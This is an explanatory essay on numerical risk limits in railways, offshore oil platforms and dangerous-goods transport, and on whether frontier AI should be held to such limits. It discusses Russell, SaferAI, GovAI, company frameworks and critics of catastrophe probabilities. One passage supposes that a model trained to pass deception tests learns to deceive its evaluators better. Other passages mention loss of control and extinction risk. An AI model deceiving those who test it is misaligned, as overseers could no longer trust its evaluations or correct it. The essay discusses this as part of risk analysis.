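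The Commission used to call such numbers "risk acceptance criteria" but renamed them "design targets" to distinguish them from the overall risk of a railway. It forbids their use as a target for a whole national system. In a country with 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year, a function that fails once in a billion hours would fail somewhere in the fleet about once in 200 years. If each train had 100 such functions, one of them would fail somewhere in the fleet about every two years.

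People nevertheless apply the number where it doesn't belong. In the conference talk *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014), a consultant at Lloyd's Register Rail Europe, noted that non-technical risks had no equivalent criterion and found it easy to use one in a billion "per X" for them. The choice of X matters because, for a train travelling at 100 km/h, one in a billion per kilometre is a hundred times more lenient than one in a billion per hour.

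The European Train Control System supervises a train's speed and how far it may travel, and its equipment may let a train exceed its safe limits at most twice in a billion hours. According to *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010), this figure came from experts from the German and French railways, who separately estimated a tolerable risk of death for a passenger based on how safe existing trains were, and attributed 2.5% of that risk to the control system. Converting a risk of death into a rate of equipment failures also requires the number of passengers, the speed and the density of traffic.

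The two railways' results differed widely. After an independent committee examined the differences in method, the experts agreed on a value that both sides could accept. It was stricter than the German calculation and became a legal requirement. Knochenhauer and colleagues remark that the experts reached it by negotiation, although both calculations followed the same principle. The figure is precise because the experts agreed on it, and engineers can test a design against it.

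### Three ways to choose a tolerable risk

EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, does not set a tolerable level of risk. A non-binding annex in its current second part, *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2017), describes three principles for choosing one. Britain has mainly used ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), France the rule that a new system must be no worse than an existing one, and Germany minimum endogenous mortality.

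ALARP, with the three bands of individual risk described above, takes the cost of further safety into account, but the French principle does not. It requires a new transport system to offer a level of risk "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system. "Globally" lets a designer trade one risk for another, so a driverless metro could have more accidents at its doors if it had fewer collisions. "At least" implies that safety should improve over time.

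This rule avoids an argument about how safe is safe enough by adopting the level of risk people already tolerate. However, it requires an equivalent system for comparison, which a wholly new technology may not have. The rule also resembles the marginal risk that AI developers prefer to report. On railways, the comparison limits total risk because new signalling usually replaces the old, but a new AI model is usually added to those already in use.

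Minimum endogenous mortality produces a number for one person from a death rate. As Knochenhauer and colleagues present it, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Take the yearly rate of death from natural causes, such as illness, at the age when it is lowest. In well-developed countries that is between 5 and 15, and the rate is about 2 in 10,000.
2. Assume that a person is exposed to 20 technical systems at the same time, of which the railway is one.
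3. Allow each system to add at most 5% of the minimum rate. That is 1 in 100,000 a year.
4. Divide by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives about 1.1 in a billion per hour.

The yearly limit is ten times stricter than Britain's limit for the public and ten times more lenient than the Dutch limit for homes. The hourly figure is calculated for a person exposed all year round. Someone who spends 500 hours a year on trains at that hourly risk has a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.75 million. Using the hourly figure as a limit for passengers is therefore much stricter than the yearly limit requires.

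There is some confusion about what the 2 in 10,000 measures. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* defines it as deaths from "technological facts", which include work, transport, do-it-yourself and sport. This definition changes the justification for the limit but not the arithmetic. If the rate covers only illness, 20 systems at their limits would together double a healthy child's risk of death, but if it already covers technology, the 20 allowances add up to the risk that technology imposes today. Neither definition gives a reason for choosing 20 systems, although the limit depends directly on that number.

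### Dangerous goods in transit

None of these railway numbers depends on how many people one accident kills. Britain's 1991 study of dangerous substances in transport, by the official committee that took its benchmark from Canvey Island, used F-N curves instead. A plant's F-N curve covers accidents at one site, but a tank wagon of chlorine passes fields, suburbs and stations. Because the number of people within reach keeps changing, an analyst has to add up the possible accidents along a route or across the whole country.

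The line with a slope of −1 through that benchmark (500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year) is F = 0.1/N. It would tolerate an accident with ten or more deaths once in a hundred years. That might be acceptable for one locality, but a country with many such places would have such accidents far more often. The committee tried scaling the benchmark up by tonnage, but then a country that moves twice as much chlorine gets twice the allowance, and it is hard to say whether that is tolerable without deciding how much chlorine the country should move. Under limits per train-kilometre, the tolerated number of deaths also grows with traffic.

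### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British sector of the North Sea. Fire then burst the gas pipelines that connected it to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 men. Many of them died as smoke entered the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for evacuation.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators make a safety case for each installation. Britain put this into law in the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. A safety case is a document in which the operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident, evaluates the risks and explains how it controls them. Under the 2005 version of the regulations, HSE had to accept the case before the installation could operate. The operator must show that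 the platform is safe enough, and the inspector looks for flaws in the operator's argument.

Cullen also recommended that every offshore installation have a temporary refuge, according to HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges*. The refuge is a protected place, often the accommodation block, where people can survive a major accident while the crew tries to control it or prepares to leave.

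The refuge has its own limit. Each operator states a minimum endurance time and must show that accidents that would make the refuge fail within that time have a combined frequency of no more than about 1 in 1,000 a year. The operator must reduce the frequency further wherever reasonably practicable. If the frequency is close to the limit, HSE requires a very rigorous demonstration before it accepts that further measures would be grossly disproportionate.

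HSE also limits one worker's risk of death to 1 in 1,000 a year, but that is different from a limit on refuge failure. A refuge failure may kill everybody inside or nobody. If a refuge at its limit holds 100 people and a failure would kill half of them, somebody who spends half the year on board has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 4,000, well inside the limit for workers. But the platform has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident with 50 deaths, five times the frequency that HSE regards as intolerable at a major industrial site onshore.

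Later guidance concentrates on the refuge's integrity, meaning whether it stays habitable for long enough. Engineers pressurise the refuge, measure how fast it leaks and work out how often the outside air replaces the air inside. They then estimate how quickly smoke or gas would build up and when it would incapacitate people. In the simplest model, where the air inside mixes evenly, the concentration of smoke after t hours, as a share of the concentration outside, is

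1 − e^(−at)

where a is the number of air changes per hour. With half an air change per hour, the smoke inside reaches 39% of the outside level after one hour. With a tenth of an air change, it reaches about 10%. An inspector can check a leak test on the platform itself, which is not possible for an estimated frequency of explosions. The frequency limit remains as well, because a well-sealed refuge may still be next to equipment that explodes too often.

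### Counting only the time with people on board

Some small platforms have no permanent crew, and workers visit only for maintenance and inspection. For these platforms, some operators and their consultants calculated how often the refuge would fail in a year, multiplied that by the share of the year when the platform was staffed, and put the product in the safety case, still labelled "per year". HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, a circular to inspectors, explains why this was wrong.

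Suppose a refuge would fail 4 times in 1,000 years, on a platform with people on board for 36 days a year, or about a tenth of the time. Multiplying the failure frequency by the fraction of time people are on board gives 4 in 10,000 a year, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, although the refuge's real failure frequency is four times the limit. HSE said that this practice could mask a figure in the intolerable region, as it does here.

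Nobody dies if a refuge fails while the platform is empty, and the operators' figure of 4 in 10,000 is a fair estimate of how often it would fail with people inside, provided that accidents are equally likely at all times. HSE accepts adjusting for time spent on the platform when calculating individual risk, which depends on how long a person is exposed. But the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to the refuge, and concerns how well it would protect whoever is there. During a visit, the refuge is just as likely to fail as if the platform were always occupied.

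Accidents may also be spread unevenly over the year. Visiting workers open pipes, lift loads and restart machinery, so leaks may well be more likely while they are on board. If so, the multiplication would understate even the risk it was supposed to measure.

HSE told inspectors to look for the adjustment and undo it. If the unadjusted figure was at or near the limit, the operator had to review the calculation and the refuge's definition, structure and protection, then make suitable improvements. An operator could replace pessimistic assumptions with more realistic ones only if it documented and justified each change.

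### Norway's limits for each type of accident

Norway's regulator requires offshore operators to set their own risk criteria for workers, third parties, the environment and the loss of a platform's main safety functions. The industry's standard for risk analysis lists the qualities of good criteria but suggests no values. Knochenhauer and colleagues collected examples of criteria, including a fatal accident rate below 10 deaths per 100 million hours on average and below 25 for specially exposed groups. For somebody who works 2,000 hours a year, these limits equal an annual risk of death of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000. For third parties, operators have used the line F = 0.01/N, the same as HSE's line for chemical sites.

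The best-known Norwegian limit concerns accidents that a platform is not built to survive. Engineers choose the fires, explosions, collisions and other events that the structure must withstand, and call the more extreme ones residual accidental events. For each type of accident, the frequency with which these residual events impair a main safety function must be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Haugen and Rausand attribute this limit to the Norwegian safety authority.

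The Norwegian limit is numerically ten times lower than the British limit for refuges, but it applies to each type of accident separately, while the British limit covers all accidents together. Knochenhauer and colleagues describe its use on a drilling rig, with eight accident categories (such as blowouts, collisions and falling loads) and seven safety functions (such as escape routes, lifeboats and living quarters that serve as a safe haven). If all eight categories were at their limits, the safe haven would fail in 8 out of 10,000 years, which is nearly the British figure.

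Some specialists doubt that offshore operators should have numerical risk criteria. They worry that analysts who start with a fixed number will concentrate on meeting it and neglect cheaper or safer solutions. Supporters reply that without a criterion, nobody can trace how a risk estimate led to a decision.

### Comparing the limits

| Limit | Event | Value | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU common target, passengers | Weighted death or injury | 170 per billion passenger train-km | A national railway |
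| EU design target | Failure that could directly cause a catastrophe | 1 per billion operating hours | One function |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Death of one person | 1 in 100,000 a year | One technical system |
| British refuge limit | Loss of the refuge within its endurance time | 1 in 1,000 a year | All accidents on a platform |
| Norwegian safety-function limit | Loss of one main safety function | 1 in 10,000 a year | One type of accident |

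Most of these limits derive from risks that already existed. The EU based its limits on each country's past accidents, the French and German railways used the safety of existing trains, and minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of children. In both industries, an operator or government that exceeds a limit generally has to explain why and propose improvements, while operations usually continue. Every limit applies to something that an identifiable organisation controls, such as a signalling function, a refuge or a national network.

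The numbers in the table can't be ranked without further information because their units differ. For passengers, the EU also has a common target of 1.65 weighted deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, which can be converted to a yearly risk. A commuter who travels 10,000 km a year at that rate has a yearly risk of about 1 in 60,000, which is above the limit of 1 in 100,000 from minimum endogenous mortality. At Britain's reference value, the same commuter's risk is about 1 in 3.6 million. These figures slightly overstate the risk of death because they include injuries.

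Converting a refuge's failure rate into a risk of death requires knowing how many people are on board, for how long, and how many would die if it failed. The choice of unit also matters as an industry grows. If rail traffic doubles, a railway can meet its target per train-kilometre while twice as many people die, whereas a yearly limit on the whole railway would force it to become safer.

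## The case for holding frontier AI to the limits other industries meet

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, wants governments to cap the risk of human extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he argued that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

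That multiple implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Whitworth cites public estimates of similar size from AI executives: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, although Amodei was speaking of catastrophic harm and none of the three figures has a time period. If the 10% figure covered the next ten years, the yearly risk would be about 1%, and AI's risk would be 1 million to 10 million times the ceiling.

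Russell's ceiling doesn't follow from the meltdown figure by a formula. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that he has also used a meltdown risk of 1 in a million a year, ten times higher, with the same 1 in 100 million for extinction, which is about the risk from an asteroid. The ceiling is lenient if acceptable risk should fall in proportion to the number of deaths. Extinction would kill a million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 8,000, yet Russell asks only that it be 10 to 100 times rarer. He also wants limits on other harms. *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* quotes him telling NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

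### An equal claim to protection

People who would extend industrial limits to AI start from HSE's equity criterion. They reason that someone with a right to protection from a refinery has the same right to protection from an AI company.

An event that kills everyone gives each person a risk of death equal to the event's probability, so the risk of extinction from AI can be compared directly with limits on individual risk. Britain's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, adds up to about 0.75% over 75 years, roughly the time left until 2100. Anyone who thinks AI has more than a 0.75% chance of causing extinction by then must also think that it puts every member of the public above the British limit. The equivalent threshold for the Dutch limit at homes is 0.0075%. Neither calculation depends on whether one large accident is worse than many small ones.

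Nuclear engineers have long asked how safe is safe enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, with the early work on this question. Starr described a way of valuing harm in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On that view, a small total harm does not excuse a heavy burden on one person, which is also why limits on individual risk exist.

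Astronauts accept much higher risks. NASA tolerates a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is nearer 1 in 100. But astronauts know the odds and volunteer. Russell objects that AI companies are gambling with people's lives without asking them, and in Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he compares this to Russian roulette.

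### Who sets the limit, and when

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, defines a "risk tolerance" as a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, it combines probability and severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage a year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can attach a probability to a scenario, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues use these examples to illustrate the format and don't propose a level.

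The tolerance is described as the product of probability and severity, but "an X% chance of $Y million" states the two separately, as a point on an F-N graph does.

As Koessler and colleagues propose, the developer starts from the tolerance and maps the steps that lead to harm, here assigning a probability to each. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and the level of safeguards that would keep the risk within the tolerance once a model reaches that score. If the safeguards aren't available, it stops development until they are.

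Any two of the tolerance, the danger sign and the safeguards determine the third. In a hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, its developer needs a certain grade of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues add that AI developers have few safeguards against the worst outcomes, so to stay within the tolerance a developer has to limit what its models can do.

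Stating the tolerance first matters because otherwise it is only implied by the safeguards a developer chooses, and outsiders can't see it. Campos and colleagues fear that the risk will then rise with each model while the safeguards become less and less adequate. A developer that had publicly committed to a limit beforehand could not let the risk exceed it without breaking that commitment.

Anthropic's 2025 safety policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the capability well enough. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that an estimate putting the risk below a stated percentage would justify the omission, but ignorance does not. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers argue against building superintelligence at the current level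 of understanding. Collman and colleagues also found that Anthropic had deleted an earlier promise to plan its finances for a pause in training. A company can rewrite a limit it sets for itself, so fixing the number in advance is of little use unless somebody else controls it.

A review of five company frameworks found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reached a similar result in late 2025. Almost every company scored below 10% for defining its risk tolerance, and Meta scored highest at 22%. xAI named a quantity of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no company combined severity with probability.

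Campos and colleagues would have regulators set the limit through democratic processes, as the FAA does for aircraft. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI paper, proposes that developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with the limit before certifying a model. Other industries don't all work this way. Norway's offshore operators write their own risk criteria, and Stanley and colleagues found chemical companies whose targets differed by orders of magnitude. These examples show how limits can vary without a common standard, but they also show that some industries let companies choose their own limits.

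Other industries also don't rely on probabilities alone. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Under its programme for keeping submarines watertight, the US Navy doesn't accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues conclude that for the most severe AI harms the probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove it. This is a stricter requirement than the aircraft test, which shows only that the design survives a chosen failure. Touzet and colleagues concede that developers can't supply such a proof for current models, whose internal logic nobody designed and whose possible behaviours nobody can list.

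### AI on a refinery's risk matrix

A limit in common units would also let legislatures compare AI with hazards they already regulate. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer tries this in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. Refineries sort hundreds of risks on a matrix by severity and by yearly probability, in steps of ten. An ageing tower with a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing and killing bystanders ranks much higher than a toxic leak with a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning one operator. Managers may tolerate a serious risk while they schedule repairs, but the worst risks can shut the plant. The highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, which is about an American's risk of dying in a car crash. HSE made the same comparison for its public limit.

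For AI, the engineer uses the median answer of 5–10% from the 2023 survey of AI specialists and remarks that this would need a larger matrix. The survey question had no end date, but if the 5% covers a century, the annual risk is about 1 in 1,950. That is five times the frequency a refinery accepts for an accident that kills one person, and this event would kill 8 billion.

The engineer cautions that the estimate covers an entire field rather than one project and leaves out the benefits of AI. But the engineer argues that the comparison would hold even under "questionable assumptions" that cut the probability by a few orders of magnitude. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, about 1 in 2 million a year, it would still amount to 4,000 expected deaths a year.

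Safety tests may not justify lowering the estimate of a model's risk. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, like a flat tyre, from hidden ones, like a flat spare that the driver discovers only when it's needed. Developers can test whether a model deceives them, but training it to pass the test may also train it to deceive them better. The failure would then be hidden, and the estimate of residual risk would fall while the danger remained.

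The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 10%, that leaves a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. This is well above the 3 in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept for the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. Even if the remaining risk were spread over a century, it would be 100 to 1,000 times Russell's more lenient ceiling. On these guesses, a ceiling like Russell's would rule out advanced AI even after the reforms the engineer recommends.

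### Four thousand times the risk of flying

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports a survey in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He describes AI as at least 4,000 times riskier according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

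Noetel doesn't show how he got these multiples. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats them and lists the survey's November 2025 technical report below. The multiples appear to come from the median answers in a 2022 forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The reconstruction below assumes a population of 8 billion, a period of 75 years and a catastrophe that kills either exactly a tenth of humanity or everyone.

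| | Forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 1.6% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 32 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from other catastrophes | 13 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 air deaths | 4,000 | 28,000 |

The result is close to both published multiples. If Noetel's group had used the full 2% and 12% chances of catastrophe, it would have counted extinction twice and got multiples of about 4,300 and 30,000. The aeroplane comparison is also consistent, since 600,000 deaths a year equals five aircraft a day with about 330 people on each.

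Extinction accounts for 71% of the forecasters' expected deaths and 77% of the experts', although both groups consider it the less likely event. The total therefore depends mostly on the smallest and least certain probability in the table. But even if extinction were impossible and the forecasters' whole 2% referred to events that kill a tenth of humanity, the multiple would still be about 1,400.

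The image of daily crashes is also misleading because expected deaths per year don't distinguish a steady toll from a small chance of catastrophe. Everyone would see five crashes a day, whereas the forecasters' figures imply a 98% chance that no such AI catastrophe happens by 2100.

The multiple also changes with the unit. Six hundred thousand expected deaths a year among 8 billion people give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 13,000. The experts' figures give about 1 in 1,900. These can be set against the risk of a flight:

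| Comparison | Forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide expected deaths per year, AI against flying | 4,000 | 28,000 |
| One year of AI risk against one flight | 2,200 | 16,000 |
| One year of AI risk against ten flights | 220 | 1,600 |
| One day of AI risk against one flight | 6 | 43 |

Noetel's unit also depends on how much people fly. If air traffic doubled and each flight stayed as safe, 300 people would die each year and the forecasters' multiple would fall to 2,000, even though neither technology's safety had changed. The 150 deaths also come from aviation's safety record rather than its limit. The design objective of one accident in 10 million flight hours allows a risk of 1 in 5 million on a two-hour flight, six times the recorded risk. Against that standard, the 2,200 in the second row becomes about 370.

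### Whether another unit would close the gap

Noetel responds to such objections that even the lowest estimates are far above what the public will tolerate. The last table supports him, since all its multiples are above 1, but his claim is harder to support against Britain's individual risk limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. The forecasters' estimate of 1 in 13,000 is within that limit, while the experts' 1 in 1,900 is five times the limit. The two estimates are 75 and 520 times the Dutch limit.

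A risk just inside the British limit would still carry a heavy duty under ALARP to reduce it. Britain values preventing a death at £2 million, so preventing 600,000 expected deaths a year would be worth £1.2 trillion a year, before any factor for gross disproportion.

Britain's societal criterion gives a less clear result. The forecasters' estimate of 2% by 2100 is about 1 in 3,700 a year, slightly more frequent than the 1 in 5,000 that HSE regards as intolerable for 50 or more deaths at one site. But AI is developed at more than one site, and if ten companies shared the risk equally, each would be at 1 in 37,000, well within the criterion. The AI figure is alarming because the event would kill at least 800 million people, not 50, so the comparison depends on how far to tighten the limit as the deaths increase.

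The choice of forecaster matters more than the choice of unit. The 272 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes, but people who agree on that can disagree enormously about the probability. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that the 5th percentile of extinction estimates among the tournament's experts and forecasters was about 1 in a million by 2100, and the 95th was 37%. The lower estimate works out to about 100 expected deaths a year, fewer than in aviation, and the higher one to 260,000 times as many as in aviation. Only Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year gives the same result for both estimates. Both exceed it, though the lower one, at about 1 in 80 million a year, does so only slightly.

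Defenders of a limit can answer that this disagreement counts against the developer. Koch reports that Russell would require the developer to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control is below the threshold. Nobody could do that while estimates range from one in a million to more than one in three. According to the MIRI engineer, a mature industry facing a credible risk of this size would halt operations until its most senior experts' estimates converged on a much lower figure. Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any number an AI company publishes, and they consider that the main reason to publish one.

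## The case against deciding by catastrophe probabilities

Many people who take catastrophic AI risk seriously think an estimate of that risk should not determine whether a company may release a model. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on those thresholds. Most large developers also decide by capability thresholds, usually without stating the level of risk they are based on. Other critics want governments to disregard the probabilities, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

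### From a tolerable risk to a safeguard

The GovAI procedure starts with a risk threshold, and whoever sets it has to decide what it covers. A threshold that covers fewer kinds of accident should be stricter, because each kind is only part of the total risk. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

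The threshold also needs a time period. Twelve months would suit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. It needs a geographic area, which for AI may have to be the whole world, whereas American nuclear regulators count people within 50 miles of a reactor. Finally, it needs a rule for which harms count. The rule could include only direct harm that would not have happened without the model. An attack planned with the model's help would then count, but a job lost to the model would not.

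Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Next, the company would build a risk model, beginning with a few important scenarios because nobody can list every way a general-purpose system could lead to harm. The company would set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold, then choose safeguards that would keep the risk within the limit once an AI model reaches that level.

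Suppose a regulator decides that one AI model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that two groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has to get through five stages. Model A helps a little with planning. Model B also helps to grow the agent and turn it into a usable form.

| Stage | No AI help | Model A | Model B |
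|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Acquisition | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Magnification | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Formulation | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One group succeeds | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 19,200 | 1 in 6,400 |
| Attacks per year, two groups | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Added by the model, per year | none | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 4,700 |

Model A stays within the limit, but Model B exceeds it by a factor of 21. The capability threshold therefore belongs between them, at the point where a model gives real help with magnification and formulation. To release Model B, the company would need safeguards that deny its help to just over 95% of the groups that seek it.

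The answer depends on the number of groups. With 20 a year, even Model A would add four times the permitted risk. With one every ten years, Model B would be almost exactly at the limit even without safeguards. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of the true number, but AI companies mostly don't, and the agencies know less than the companies about what the models can do. Koessler and colleagues cite this split in knowledge as one reason AI risk estimates are so unreliable.

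### Estimates that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not settle them alone, as long as the estimates remain unreliable. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto.

This gives companies a lot of discretion. If a company estimates that its capability threshold permits more risk than its risk threshold allows, Koessler and colleagues would still let it keep the capability threshold when the model is very useful or there is good reason to distrust the estimate. An outsider could hardly tell a good reason from an excuse without repeating the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators may have to do so.

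Stating a limit in advance also gives a company a reason to estimate the risk as low. In the example, a developer that wanted to release Model B could assume one group every ten years instead of two a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outsiders and asking different experts to estimate each stage, so that no single expert can steer the total.

A regulator also cannot simply copy a limit from elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules for hazardous materials in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

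The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes its members' practice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). They generally use two thresholds in sequence. A model first crosses a capability threshold, such as PhD-level skill in biology, and the company then judges whether the model is safe enough to release with safeguards in place. A limit on tolerable risk would apply at this second step, but the companies use words rather than a number. OpenAI considers whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

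The forum says AI risk estimates are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering because the uncertainty is greater. Nuclear engineers can often use past rates of component failure, while numerical estimates for AI often rest on expert opinion. The forum also notes that company frameworks focus more on deliberate misuse than aviation's risk rules do. Britain's ONR treats deliberate attack as a reason to rely less on numbers, but that reason doesn't apply when a model causes harm that nobody intended.

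### Reference classes and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right: past cases, a theory, and the forecaster's own record.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. A Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015, although a forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant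 to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers can still estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as energy rises, and they can extend that relationship to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests then help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture.

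Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated the computation needed for human-level AI by assuming it is about as much as a brain uses. Even if they are right, the estimate only indicates roughly when the technology could arrive, not how likely people are to lose control of it.

Representatives of AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries and the EU raised some of the same difficulties at a 2025 workshop that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held alongside the Paris AI summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants found aviation-style limits hard to set because AI systems keep changing, have few recorded incidents and serve many purposes. Not all of them rejected probabilities, and some pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

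That reply is only partly convincing, because reactor designers could build an estimate from recorded failures of pumps and valves. But it does show that a regulator need not wait for a record of disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this, since they call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree and accept that AI estimates could improve, although they don't expect it.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

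Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record counts for little when they predict AI catastrophe without past cases or a theory to support the prediction. Somebody who has often been right about elections deserves some trust about the next one, but their record would count for little if they announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

Track records are especially uninformative about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. They ask how many forecasts it would take before the exact forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score.

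Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. A common way to score them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The exact forecaster's average advantage per event is then

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

while luck typically moves the score for a single event by about 0.2. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily, they put it at about a hundred million.

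These figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Even then, each forecaster would have to answer ten questions a day for 27 years, so no realistic record could show whether a person who says 1% is overestimating a tiny risk.

The logarithmic score also discourages forecasters from reporting probabilities near zero, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 1 in a million and 1 in 100 gets the best score on average by reporting the mean, about 1 in 200. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one reason why estimates of AI risk may be too high, and add that people who think AI is extremely powerful tend to go into AI research. But the mean is also the right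 figure for calculating expected deaths, so 1 in 200 is not too high for this forecaster.

### Acting on a number that nobody can justify

Precise figures can also mislead the people who use them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%.

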